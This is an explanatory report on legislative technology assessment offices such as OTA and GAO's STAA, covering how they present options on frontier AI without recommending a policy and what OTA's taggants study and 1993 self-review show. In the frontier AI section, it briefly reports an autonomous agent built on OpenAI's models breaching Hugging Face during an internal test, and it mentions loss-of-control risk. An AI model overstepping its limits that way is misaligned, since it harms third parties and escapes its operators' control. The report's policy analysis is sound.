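# Technology assessment bodies that advise legislatures on AI without recommending a policy

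## What non-advocating assessment bodies are and why legislatures create them

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform a public decision. Several legislatures keep a standing office for this work. The staff research what a technology can do, describe the legislature's options and their probable effects, and leave the choice to the elected members. The best-known such office was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and defunded in 1995. On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced a bill to revive it so that lawmakers would have independent expertise on AI, cybersecurity and other emerging technologies, as MeriTalk reported in *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*.

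Congress is deciding what rules should bind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and its developers, the companies that train those models. The sponsors are concerned that nearly everyone who advises members on this has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements and industry-led standards. Anthropic has called for independent evaluators inside the companies and for slower development. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says slowing down is unnecessary. The New Republic, which compared these positions in the autumn of 2026, reported that trade associations, labor groups, academics and AI safety organizations were also promoting their own theories.

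Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia ($2.2 million), Anthropic ($2.1 million) and OpenAI ($1.5 million) each set a quarterly record, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Exame adds that a declared sum does not show that a company got what it wanted. But where members lack technical knowledge, company-sponsored briefings tend to fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction.

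Congress has plenty of information, but Tudor and Warner (2019) argued in *The Congressional Futures Office* that it lacked "absorptive capacity", a term from management research for the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They noted that in 2017 members and staff opened the reports and other products of Congress's own research service more than 658,300 times, and that the country had over 1,800 think tanks. Their diagnosis supported their case for a new congressional office, but it is plausible. A member who has heard from all the interested parties still has to work out which of their claims are true, what nobody knows yet, and what each proposed rule would do.

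### Findings, options and recommendations

To advise without advocating, an assessment body must distinguish between findings, policy options and recommendations. A finding is a statement about what is true or likely. A policy option is one of several courses of action that an assessment describes, along with their likely effects, without endorsing any of them. A recommendation is a statement that the legislature should take a particular course.

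A case from 1980 shows the difference between findings, options and recommendations. Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers of explosives add taggants, chemical markers that investigators could in theory recover from bomb debris and trace back through the supply chain. The manufacturers told members that the scheme was costly and would not work, and Congress asked OTA about it. As The New Republic retells it, OTA's findings were that taggants could help law enforcement, but that there were genuine technical doubts about their safety and about the cost of tracing. An option would take the form "Congress could require taggants in all commercial explosives, which would help investigators and raise costs," and would be listed with other options, including doing nothing. "Congress should require taggants" would be a recommendation, and OTA did not make one. Congress decided against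 the mandate, as the manufacturers had wanted, but members did not have to rely on the manufacturers for the facts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now also makes technology assessments and follows the same rule. The options described in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) endorse no particular course, and GAO expressly separates them from the recommendations that its audit reports often contain. GAO addresses the options to agencies, standards-setting organizations and industry as well as to legislators, and warns that a list of options may be incomplete. It can still report what would happen, and state its findings as bluntly as the evidence allows, as long as it does not go on to say what Congress ought to do.

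### Why Congress wanted experts of its own

In the 1960s, members of Congress worried about relying on the executive branch for technical advice, because federal agencies proposed the big technical programs and employed most of the people who understood them. George Miller, who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith, and insisted that they were "not the rubber stamps of the administrative branch." Senator Edward Bartlett objected the same year that committees were relying on testimony from the same scientists who had thought up a program and would spend the money once Congress approved it. During the 1972 debate on creating OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional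 Research Service report, collects these statements. It also quotes Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, who wrote that many people saw the new office as part of Congress's reassertion of authority against President Nixon. That can only be part of the explanation, since Miller and Bartlett were complaining more than five years before Nixon took office.

Not everyone was persuaded. Some members worried about the cost of another bureaucracy and wanted to hand the work to an existing agency. They lost, and Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. The Act gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying a technology. It then listed the steps:

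- identify the impacts, and trace cause and effect where possible;
- identify other technical methods of carrying out a given program, and other programs that would reach the same goal;
- estimate the impacts of these alternatives and compare them;
- report where knowledge is too thin and somebody needs to do more research.

Congress would then use the results as "one factor" in its deliberations. The list does not include recommending a policy. The Act did not quite forbid recommendations either, since it let the Technology Assessment Board, the committee of members that governed OTA, report one if a majority agreed. Not recommending policies was largely a habit that OTA acquired. According to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, came to see that as a mistake, and never did so again.

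The word "beneficial" in the Act matters because technology assessment is easily mistaken for a search for reasons to stop a technology. Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle*, an early commentary, argued that assessment could also encourage technology, by identifying desirable technologies that may never appear because no single producer can profit from them for long.

Emilio Daddario, the congressman who did most of the early work on the idea, had already set out its limits in a 1967 statement. He sorted consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain. He thought assessment would mainly deal with short-term effects that analysts could predict "with a useful degree of probability". For uncertain effects whose severity nobody knew, he mostly recommended more research, experiments and pilot projects. He also called assessment an aid to judgment, not a substitute for it. This program is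 sensible for a pesticide or a new kind of aircraft but fits frontier AI less well, because the effects of AI that alarm people most belong in Daddario's uncertain class.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress a way to check the executive. When the Reagan administration moved in 1983 to use polygraphs more widely in leak investigations, Congress asked OTA whether the machines worked. OTA concluded that a polygraph could register signs of stress but could not reliably show whether lying or some other anxiety had caused the stress. Congress paused the expansion while it considered the evidence.

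Bartlett's complaint still largely applies today. The experts with an interest in the outcome now work mainly for AI developers, and Congress has less control over them than it had over federal scientists, whose salaries it funded. Transformer makes the related point that many of the people who understand AI well already work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation, at salaries Congress could not match.

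### Laying out the choices, or telling members what to do

At the House Committee on Science hearing *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006), Jon Peha, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, explained what an assessment body adds. He said Congress normally learns by watching people with competing interests argue. This works well for questions of priorities, such as cheaper cars against lower fuel consumption, because members understand the trade-off and can apply their own values to it. He said it works poorly for highly technical questions, such as network neutrality, the dispute over whether internet providers may treat some traffic differently. According to Peha, advocates on all sides gave misleading simplifications of how the internet works, and even he could not separate substance from rhetoric until he had done an assessment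 himself.

In an article attached to his testimony, Peha added a less obvious reason, which is that interested parties raise only the subjects they have a stake in. After Hurricane Katrina, companies pressed Congress to fix emergency radio systems by buying their equipment or by reassigning television frequencies. Some plans to free up frequencies would have made it harder for rescue services to talk to one another, and some plans to improve communication between services would have worsened the shortage of frequencies. Other problems might have mattered more than either, but nobody had brought them to Congress's attention, possibly because nobody stood to gain by it.

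Peha thought Congress needed balanced analysis that identifies the possible policies and the pros and cons of each "without telling Congress what to do." He contrasted this with the work of the National Academies, the private, nonprofit scientific bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government. An Academies panel brings diverse experts together to write a consensus report, which all of them must agree on and which usually recommends a course of action. Peha called such studies valuable, but said that members often want somebody to frame the issue and would rather settle it themselves.

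Tudor and Warner observe that the need to agree also pushes consensus committees toward narrower technical questions, on which agreement is possible. Blair, who had moved from OTA to the Academies, conceded that the Academies' process was less well equipped to judge policy alternatives that depend on values. However, a unanimous recommendation is easy to act on, while a list of options can leave an overworked member little closer to a decision. Frontier AI makes this trade-off harder because the questions a panel could agree on may be quite different from the ones Congress has to vote on.

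Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's chairman, had voted to keep OTA but warned its admirers not to expect too much from it. He thought the most dangerous fallacy in Washington was "If you knew what I know, you would think like I think." He suspected that much of the mourning for OTA was disappointment with what Congress had decided. An assessment body cannot prevent that disappointment, and it should not try to if its role is to leave the choice to members.

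Audit agencies, think tanks and regulators do related but different work. Audit agencies mostly look back at whether a program worked and how its money was spent. Only 14 of the 633 reports that GAO completed in 2018 were explicitly about science and technology. Think tanks can look ahead, but many have an ideological leaning or take money from companies with an interest in the issue. Regulators write and enforce rules under powers that a legislature has already granted, so they mostly act after the legislature has made the choice that an assessment is meant to inform.

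Government AI testing institutes are the newest of the organizations that resemble assessment bodies, and the easiest to mistake for one. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI systems and develops voluntary guidelines. A draft bill of June 2026 would have established it in law with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Britain has the AI Security Institute. These institutes can run a model and measure what it does. OTA could not, because the 1972 Act barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities. But a test result is not a comparison of laws, and the institutes belong to the executive branch. Peha's analogy applies to them: Congress has its own budget office because it could not oversee the nation's finances if it relied on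 the White House for the analysis.

### The bodies that recur

OTA remains the model for most of the discussion. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in its 23 years. The others are these:

- **STAA**, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, is the part of GAO that took up OTA's kind of work in 2019. It has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Besides assessments with policy options, GAO lists two-page briefings, papers on trends and audits of federal agencies among its products.
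- **CRS**, the Congressional Research Service, answers members' questions and writes background reports. Tudor and Warner criticize it for working almost entirely from what others have already written, which is a handicap when a technology is new.
- **TAB**, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, is a unit that a research institute runs for the German parliament. It has outlived its American namesake by three decades.
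- **POST**, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, serves both houses of the UK Parliament and is best known for short briefings.
- **STOA** is the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. Its members are politicians, who commission studies largely from outside researchers.
- **OPECST**, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, fits the definition least well. Deputies and senators write its reports themselves, and they do make recommendations.

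The European bodies and some associates elsewhere meet in a network called EPTA.

### Frontier AI and the risks before legislators

The most advanced AI systems keep changing, so a law that regulates them has to define which systems it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would cover a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would require companies that train frontier models to disclose facts about the models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the government, and let independent organizations check their work, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

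One risk behind these bills is that people will use a model to mount cyberattacks or to help make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for such capabilities before their release. A June 2026 executive order had set up only voluntary access for the government. Gottheimer said that a central disagreement in Congress is whether voluntary testing is enough, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

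Legislators also hear warnings about loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues objectives that its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The Kill Switch Act addresses this concern by proposing to let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. This gap is a finding, and reporting it implies no view on whether the bill is a good one. An assessment body exists to help legislators by also pointing out their policy options, which here include widening the definitions,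 dealing with testing inside companies in a separate law, or deciding that the gap is harmless.

The remaining risk is large-scale economic disruption, especially to jobs. Representative Lori Trahan named the workforce alongside national security and safety when she and Representative Jay Obernolte released their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Their draft would have directed the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI to federal surveys, which suggests the drafters thought the existing statistics were inadequate.

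To help with any of this, an assessment body must first assume that its staff can separate the facts from the policy choice. They more or less could with taggants, but it is harder with a shutdown power, because deciding how much evidence of danger is enough is partly a choice about who bears the risk of a mistake.

The body also has to assume that experts agree enough for it to summarize their views. In the autumn of 2026, senior researchers and executives at AI companies were talking publicly about human extinction, while Nvidia called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

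A legislature also needs time to study. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on June 4, 2026, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. By September, Obernolte, who called the process frustratingly slow, hoped to have a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December, six months after the first draft.

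## From a legislator's request to a published report

An assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually started with a letter from a congressional committee. The rules about who could send one are still law because Congress never repealed OTA's statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could revive the office under those rules by funding it and appointing a board. The AI Kill Switch Act raises a good question for testing the rules: what would happen if the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI system?

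### Who could ask for a study

A committee chair, the Technology Assessment Board, or OTA's director in consultation with the Board could request an assessment. Chairs could do so for themselves, for a majority of the committee, or for its ranking minority member (the senior member from the party that does not control the chamber). Other members could not request one directly. Even so, OTA received many more requests than it could accept, according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020).

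The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act would therefore have had to persuade a chair or the Board. If a chair agreed, the letter would probably have described the problem from that committee's point of view. A homeland security committee would want to know how an emergency order would reach the company and how quickly the system would stop. A commerce committee would be more likely to ask what happens to the businesses that rely on the system. Congress needs both answers before it votes, because whether any official would be willing to order a shutdown depends partly on how much damage it would do.

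*Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review of 18 assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that two-thirds had each been requested by only one committee. Six committees jointly requested one of the others. A joint letter is the obvious way to handle an AI question that crosses committee jurisdictions, but it also makes the study bigger and means the staff must work around more legislative calendars.

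Getting a study was harder for the minority party, because its senior member on a committee needed the chair to make the request. Democrats controlled the House, and so chaired all its committees, from the time OTA began work until 1995, though Republicans controlled the Senate and chaired its committees from 1981 to 1987. Jon Peha, the engineering professor who testified in 2006, was not surprised that the minority complained of bias under these conditions. He wanted both parties to oversee such an office closely enough to share the credit or blame for its work.

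The minority is likely to want a study on AI just when the majority has made up its mind. For example, a majority that has rejected shutdown powers has little reason to request a report that lists them as an option.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could loosen the rule by letting any member request a study, letting a certain number of members request one together, or letting the director start one without anyone's approval. These changes would make it easier for the minority to request studies, but whoever chose among the longer list of requests would gain much of the power that the chairs lost.

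### The Board and the director

At OTA, the Technology Assessment Board approved the requests. It had twelve voting members, with three from the majority party and three from the minority in each chamber. The director sat with them but had no vote. The chair alternated between a House member and a senator with each new Congress, but not necessarily between the parties.

If the Board's members voted by party, the result was a tie, so neither party could start a study or use the Board's other powers, such as issuing subpoenas, by itself. This protected OTA from becoming one party's research department. An evenly split Board would probably block few AI studies at present, because the main bills have sponsors from both parties and a Board could find seven votes to study them. If AI came to divide the parties, it would block more, since either side could stop a study it didn't want.

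The Board also depended on congressional leaders to fill its seats. In OTA's last Congress, the House never formally appointed its members, and the senators on the Board continued without them until the office closed.

The Board appointed the director for up to six years, long enough to outlast a change of majority, but could dismiss the director earlier. The statute barred the director and deputy director from any other employment and from holding a position in any organization under contract with OTA. Graves and Schuman would give the director of a new office more power relative to its board. That should make it easier to start a study on a subject that divides the parties, but it would also make the office's reputation for fairness depend more on one person.

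A separate Technology Assessment Advisory Council reviewed OTA's activities and findings when the Board asked it to. Its twelve members were ten people the Board appointed from outside Congress and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Emilio Daddario told a 1977 hearing that the council came out of "a hurried effort" to let the public contribute. He conceded that its role was "ill-defined". The experts who influenced individual reports mostly sat on advisory panels, and OTA set up a separate panel for each assessment.

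### The project team and its advisory panel

Congress limited OTA's permanent staff to 130 people in 1978 and to 143 from 1985, so project teams were small. The 18 projects in the 1993 review averaged four staff members, including the project director. Natural scientists or engineers directed half of the projects. Two-thirds of the teams included a social scientist or policy specialist, but only a third had a lawyer and a sixth had an economist. Most projects cost between $300,000 and $600,000.

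Four people could not supply all the knowledge needed for a study of AI shutdowns. The study would need someone who understands how companies run large models, a computer security expert, a lawyer who works on emergency powers, and probably an economist. OTA filled such gaps with contractors, often hiring them early so they could help define the study. Hiring early meant that the contractors' work changed as the question became clearer. When senators asked in 1979 about contracts that had run over time or budget, OTA replied that most of the overruns came from changes in scope.

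The staff gathered much of their material from published work and workshops, each of which project directors named as a main method in half of the 18 studies. About 30 percent of the studies relied on reports from contractors, and about 20 percent on quantitative analysis.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) tried to put a broad range of expertise and interests on each advisory panel, including people who opposed one another. The 1993 reviewers advised project directors to use the early meetings to identify the main policy issues, and the later ones to help frame and analyze the findings and options. Panel members did not have to agree with one another or endorse the final text, for which OTA took responsibility, so OTA could seat opponents together without having to find wording that suited them all.

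Putting opponents on the same panel works because they have a reason to correct each other. On a panel about taggants in explosives, a manufacturer would object to a cost estimate that was too low, and a police investigator would object if the draft understated how much the markers could help. But this did not guarantee a good account of the opponents' views. The 1993 reviewers judged that five of the 18 reports analyzed the positions of the affected groups very well and six only fairly or poorly.

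Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, called the participation of organized interest groups a bedrock principle of the office, but admitted that it took a lot of time and could still leave a panel not fully balanced. People without an organization to speak for them had less chance of a seat. OTA's analysts included few members of racial minorities, and the 1993 reviewers worried that this might affect which panelists and contractors the analysts selected.

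An AI panel would have a different weakness, because so many of the experts work for the developers or for the cloud companies that host the models, and those companies would bear the costs of a shutdown order. A project director could try to set the companies against each other, and has some room to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia publicly disagree about how much regulation the industry needs. But none of them is likely to volunteer that shutting down a system would be cheap, or that the government should see more of their internal records, because their interests coincide on those matters. A panel with engineers from five companies might therefore mistake a view that reflects their employers' shared interests for agreement among experts.

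University researchers could supply some of the missing opposition, although some consult for developers or depend on them for money or access to models. AI safety organizations have their own commitments. An assessment body can publish all these ties and pay outside specialists to check the companies' technical claims. It probably cannot fill a panel with people who understand the most advanced systems and have no stake in them, so its staff would need to recognize when a panelist's technical judgment suits their employer.

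### Outside review and release

OTA sent every assessment through several rounds of review by many outsiders with different backgrounds and opinions, and project directors relied heavily on this review. But the 1993 reviewers pointed out that draft chapters were reviewed near the end of the process. Outside reviewers could catch errors in a chapter, but only after the team had spent most of its money and time. If the homeland security committee's letter had left out the businesses that depend on an AI system, a reviewer could point out the omission only once it was expensive to fix.

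The finished report went to the committee that had requested it. OTA could also publish it, unless national security law forbade this or the Board withheld it under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. These exemptions cover defense secrets, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A study of AI shutdowns could contain defense or commercial secrets, since it might describe how an attacker could keep a system running or how a developer's data centers work. A Board might reasonably withhold those passages, but members outside the requesting committee, and the experts who might have spotted a mistake, would then have to take part of the argument on trust.

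### How GAO does it now

GAO has no governing board of legislators. The Comptroller General, who heads the agency, can start an assessment without a request. Otherwise, GAO starts one when a law requires it or when members or committees ask for it. GAO's congressional protocols, which set priorities among requests, give a committee's ranking minority member the same standing as its chair. The minority can therefore get a study more directly than it could at OTA, if GAO has the staff to do it.

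In its design handbook, GAO divides the work into four phases:

- **Initiation.** The team discusses the scope with the people who asked for the study, considers how far the technology has developed, and decides whether to include policy options.
- **Design.** The team does preliminary research, talks to agencies and outside experts, chooses its methods and writes a plan. GAO has hired the National Academies to help it find experts and bring them together.
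- **Message development.** The team collects and weighs the evidence, drafts its findings, keeps consulting the experts and, where it has included options, assesses them.
- **External review.** GAO asks outside experts, and where appropriate the relevant federal agencies and other third parties, to comment on the draft.

In an older internal guide, GAO told staff to hold a "message conference", where the main people on a project shared their final views and tried to agree on the message, meaning what they believed the evidence supported. The managers responsible for the report also had to accept the result. This gives GAO an institutional position it can defend, but a junior analyst with an inconvenient interpretation has to persuade many colleagues.

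The handbook allows experts who advise on a study's design to review the draft later. They will already understand the project, which saves time, but they are poorly placed to notice if the study began with the wrong question. For an AI study, GAO could reduce this risk by bringing in some reviewers only after a draft exists.

GAO's instructions on scope matter even more for AI. A team that intends to offer policy options first writes a policy objective, the general aim that the options should serve. Under GAO's handbook, the objective must not favor a single course of action. Yet GAO's own example, from an assessment of AI in health care, was to find options that could maximize the benefits and mitigate the challenges of AI tools used in patient care. That wording assumes that hospitals will use the tools, which is reasonable for software that helps a doctor read a scan. In a study of frontier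 AI, the main dispute in Congress may be whether developers should build or release a system at all, and an objective worded this way would leave that question out.

The handbook also suggests that teams may limit a study according to what information is available, and notes that some information may be proprietary. This is practical advice for an ordinary technology, but a team studying frontier AI that followed it too readily could leave out developers' unpublished test results and internal incident reports, which are among the things a legislator would most want examined. GAO tells teams to record what they leave out, so a careful reader could at least find the gap. Teams may also revisit the scope as circumstances change, and an AI team would probably have to, because developers could release new models before it finished.

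### Choosing topics in Germany, Britain and France

The German, British and French bodies involve legislators at different stages. In the Bundestag, the committee responsible for research oversees TAB. Committees and party groups propose subjects, and a small panel with one member from each party group chooses among them, normally by consensus. TAB's researchers then do the study and write the report, which the committee accepts before the Bundestag publishes it. Opposition parties therefore help choose every topic, but a party group that dislikes a question may be able to keep it off the list, much as half of OTA's Board could.

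A board of MPs, members of the House of Lords, outside scientists and parliamentary officials approves the subjects of POST's briefings. POST's advisers and visiting researchers, many of them doctoral students, write the briefings, and outside experts review the drafts. Because a briefing is only a few pages long, the board can approve one on a narrow AI question without committing much of the office's budget. An MP could learn from a briefing what a shutdown power is and who disagrees about it, but a few pages would hardly be enough to work through the consequences of several versions of the law.

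French legislators do far more of the work themselves. The 1983 law that created OPECST allows parliamentary committees and the governing bureau of either chamber to refer subjects to it. A bureau can act on its own initiative or at the request of a party group's leader, 60 deputies or 40 senators. Sixty deputies are about a tenth of the National Assembly, so a fairly small minority can ask for a study without the support of a committee chair from an opposing party.

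OPECST then appoints some of its own members, often a deputy and a senator, to lead the study. They hold the hearings and write the report, and OPECST's members vote on whether to publish it. A deputy who spends months questioning AI engineers probably learns more than one who receives a summary. But the members who write the report are politicians who may already have a position on AI, and colleagues who distrust them have no separate staff report to consult.

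### What OTA's staff found when they reviewed their own work

In the fall of 1992 OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked five staff members to examine how well the office analyzed policy. They finished the following spring. The team reviewed 18 reports, two from each of OTA's nine programs, that program managers had picked as examples of good policy analysis. Two reviewers read each report, and one of them interviewed its project director. The team then scored the reports on several scales from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

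The team also sought views from outside the office. Four former congressional staff members, from both parties and both chambers, wrote evaluations of 12 reports, and 13 current staff members gave telephone interviews. Ten outside policy experts came to a one-day workshop. Five former project directors wrote essays about OTA's strengths and weaknesses, and 12 recent first-time project directors described how they had managed.

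The review's design favored OTA because staff were assessing their own employer, using reports their managers were proud of, and nearly everyone they consulted already knew OTA's work. Most of those people praised it highly, and several called OTA the best policy analysis group in the government. The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise because a sample chosen this way should have shown few faults.

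When the team asked the four former congressional staff members what makes policy analysis good, they agreed most that a report should be easy to use, objective, and on time. Former and current staff thought OTA generally did well on objectivity, with some lapses, and less well on ease of use and timeliness.

The reports averaged 254 pages, and most of the current staff said they usually had time to read only the summary. The team rated ten of the 18 as very good or excellent for ease of use. In some of the others, it had trouble locating the findings and options, and about half of the reports had no index. Only seven summaries followed the order of the chapters, so readers often had to search for the evidence behind a claim. Leaving a qualification out of the summary could do real damage in an AI report. If the summary says that developers can shut down their systems, and only a chapter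 explains that nobody has tested this for copies running on other companies' computers, most offices will see only the first statement.

The team found lapses in objectivity, most of them minor, in seven of the 18 reports. One report was so one-sided, or so thinly supported, that readers could fairly have called it advocacy. A few others rested on a controversial premise they never defended. One, for example, explained how to carry out a policy without giving any reason to think the policy was worthwhile. Nobody complained that OTA consistently favored Democrats or Republicans, although one workshop participant criticized it for usually proposing more federal intervention.

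These figures are not very reliable. The team and the former congressional staff read ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses in five, but they agreed on only two. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed on 2.5 on average. OTA's readers clearly valued objectivity, but this small test gives no evidence that they could identify the same lapses in it. A new office could not assume that Republicans and Democrats, or developers and their critics, would agree more often about lapses in a report on AI.

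Timeliness drew more complaints. OTA's studies took about two years on average, as long as a Congress lasts, and some arrived after the committee had finished revising its bill. Sometimes this happened because the committee had asked for the study too late.

The team also sorted the reports by subject. Thirteen dealt with a specific problem and how to fix it, and five covered the possible effects of a new technology. The reports on specific problems scored an average of 4.1 for explaining the issue, against 3.1 for the reports on technologies, and they also did better on policy options. Five reports are too few to prove much, and the team concluded only that it may be easier to understand today's problems than to anticipate tomorrow's. If that is right, a committee would get a better report by asking how a shutdown order would work than by asking how frontier AI will affect the country. But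 the narrower question would give Congress less of the early warning that it created OTA to provide.

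## Setting out options without recommending one

Once the staff of an assessment body understand a problem, they have to work out what the legislature could do about it. They can check their findings against evidence, but the options are often laws that don't exist yet, so the staff have to predict what those laws would do. They also have to describe the options without favoring any of them.

### How GAO builds a list of options

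GAO defines a policy option as an action that may increase a technology's benefits or reduce the problems it causes. By February 2021, GAO had included such options in only four of its technology assessments and was still exploring how to make them a standard feature. An appendix to its design handbook sets out the method.

The team uses its preliminary research and the request from Congress to write the policy objective. A report without an objective will not contain options.

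The team then lists possible actions, drawing on the literature and on conversations with experts. It may group similar actions and drop any outside the study's scope. A fair list needs to include leaving things as they are, although the appendix has no instruction to include this option, because legislators can always do nothing and should know what would probably happen if they did. The list should also state who could take each action, since legislators cannot vote for something that only a company can do.

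Next the team chooses the questions it will ask about every option. GAO suggests nine: how well the option serves the objective, whom it affects, what it costs and whether it is feasible, what legal issues it raises, how large its effect would be, how easy it is to carry out, how long it takes, how uncertain the estimates are, and what unintended consequences it might have. Asking the same questions about every option protects well against favoritism. If a team dislikes licensing and lists costs only for licensing, readers will see that the costs of the other options are missing.

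Finally, the team analyzes the options and presents the advantages and drawbacks of each, which GAO calls "opportunities and considerations." GAO tells teams not to rank the options overall. They can still say which option is cheapest or quickest, but an overall ranking would require a value judgment about how much cost matters compared with safety. GAO expects teams to revise the list of options as they learn more.

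### The taggants study

OTA did something similar 40 years earlier in *Taggants in Explosives* (1980). The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs requested the report because it wanted advice on S. 333, the taggants bill. The committee asked about safety, cost, usefulness to the police, whether taggants would survive an explosion, whether bombers could remove them, what would happen if the law exempted some explosives, and what the alternatives were. OTA's advisory panel included the FBI, the New York police, several explosives and gunpowder companies, and the National Rifle Association.

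The bill covered two kinds of taggant. Identification taggants were tiny color-coded plastic chips that investigators would pick out of the debris and use to get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch of explosives. Detection taggants were microscopic capsules that gave off a vapor so that an airport machine could detect a hidden bomb.

Neither kind of taggant was ready, which made it hard to say what a law would achieve. OTA first assessed whether the existing taggants worked and were safe. It then assumed that the developers would solve any remaining problems, and estimated what a program would cost and how much it would help. Members could therefore use the report whether they doubted that taggants would ever work or were sure they would.

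OTA had little time and mostly reviewed other people's research. But earlier tests of whether investigators could find the chips had produced contradictory results, so it ran a few of its own on cars after explosions. It also sent a questionnaire to about 950 police chiefs. Only about 15 percent replied, and OTA warned that these were probably the chiefs already interested in the subject.

OTA concluded that taggants would help the police against most bombers, though perhaps not against the most sophisticated ones. It tried to estimate how many bombings a taggant program would solve or deter, but found this impossible. Only one case involving tagged explosives had ever reached court.

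Tests had found no safety problem with taggants in dynamite or black powder. But at high temperatures and concentrations, the identification taggants reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and one booster, an explosive used to set off others. OTA said the taggants should be treated as incompatible with those products until the problem was resolved.

The cost depended heavily on which program Congress had in mind:

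| Program | Identification code changes | Blasting agents | Detection machines | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Every year | Exempt | 800 | $30 million |
| Baseline | Every production shift | Exempt | 1,500 | $45 million |
| High-level | Every 10,000 pounds | Included | 5,000 | $268 million |

Blasting agents are cheap bulk explosives, mostly ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil. They made up 3.4 billion of the roughly 4 billion pounds of explosives Americans used each year. The manufacturers had read the bill as covering blasting agents, while the federal bureau developing the taggants planned to leave them out. This was one reason the two sides' cost estimates were so far apart. Showing members that the two sides had estimated the cost of tagging different sets of explosives was probably more useful than giving them another estimate.

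OTA thought its evidence was consistent with three courses of action, and noted that their order had no significance. Congress could:

- require taggants, and set up a procedure to decide when they were ready;
- put off legislation, and encourage the bureau to keep developing taggants;
- pass no law on taggants, and encourage the executive branch to look for other ways to fight bombers.

OTA added that if Congress passed a law, the Treasury Department might be the wrong department to decide when taggants were ready, because the bureau developing them was part of it. An assessment body can give this sort of advice without recommending anything, since OTA only pointed out a weakness in one option and left members to decide whether they wanted that option at all.

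Congress declined to impose the mandate, as The New Republic recounts. Switzerland began requiring identification taggants the same year. According to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*, the Swiss reported some success in solving bombings, but experts disagree about how far this result applies to the United States, partly because the two countries' explosives industries differ. OTA's study remained useful after the bill failed, when advice to vote for or against S. 333 would have lost most of its value. ATF's *Progress Report* describes how the bureau used the study again in a new review of explosives in 1996, and the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) also discussed it.

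The weakest part of the study was the options, which took up three short paragraphs at the end of the summary. The report had chapters on research, safety, cost and usefulness but none on alternatives, although the committee had asked for them. A member interested in other ways to fight bombers would have learned very little about them.

### What OTA's reviewers found wrong with its options

The Office of Technology Assessment still had this problem thirteen years later, when its 1993 staff review found that about eight of 18 reports contained little or no analysis of their options. These reports listed actions Congress could take but didn't properly estimate their effectiveness, cost or side effects, or how they compared.

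Almost all the project directors said they had spent more time and money on the problem than on the options. When the reviewers asked how the teams had developed the options, the most common answers were "brainstorming" by the staff and the project director "sitting and thinking," each mentioned for about half of the projects. The reviewers accepted that common sense is sometimes enough, but thought many options needed more rigorous work.

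Congressional staff disagreed about whether OTA should concentrate on explaining problems or on suggesting solutions. But nearly all agreed that OTA had to analyze any options it offered, and some said it might as well leave out options it didn't analyze.

Only a few of the 18 reports offered any option that would reduce the federal government's role. The reviewers thought this was partly reasonable, since OTA was writing for Congress, but warned that readers could take the omission for ideological bias.

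Seven of the reports contained what the reviewers read as a recommendation, stated or implied. This surprised them, and it is hard to reconcile with OTA's reputation for having given up recommendations after its first assessment. The reviewers judged that three reports had enough data and analysis to support their recommendations. Some of the other recommendations seemed to reflect unexplained staff preferences. OTA's analysts were unsure what the rule on recommendations was. Many of the congressional staff thought that if overwhelming evidence showed one option was the best way to reach a specified goal, OTA might be obliged to say so.

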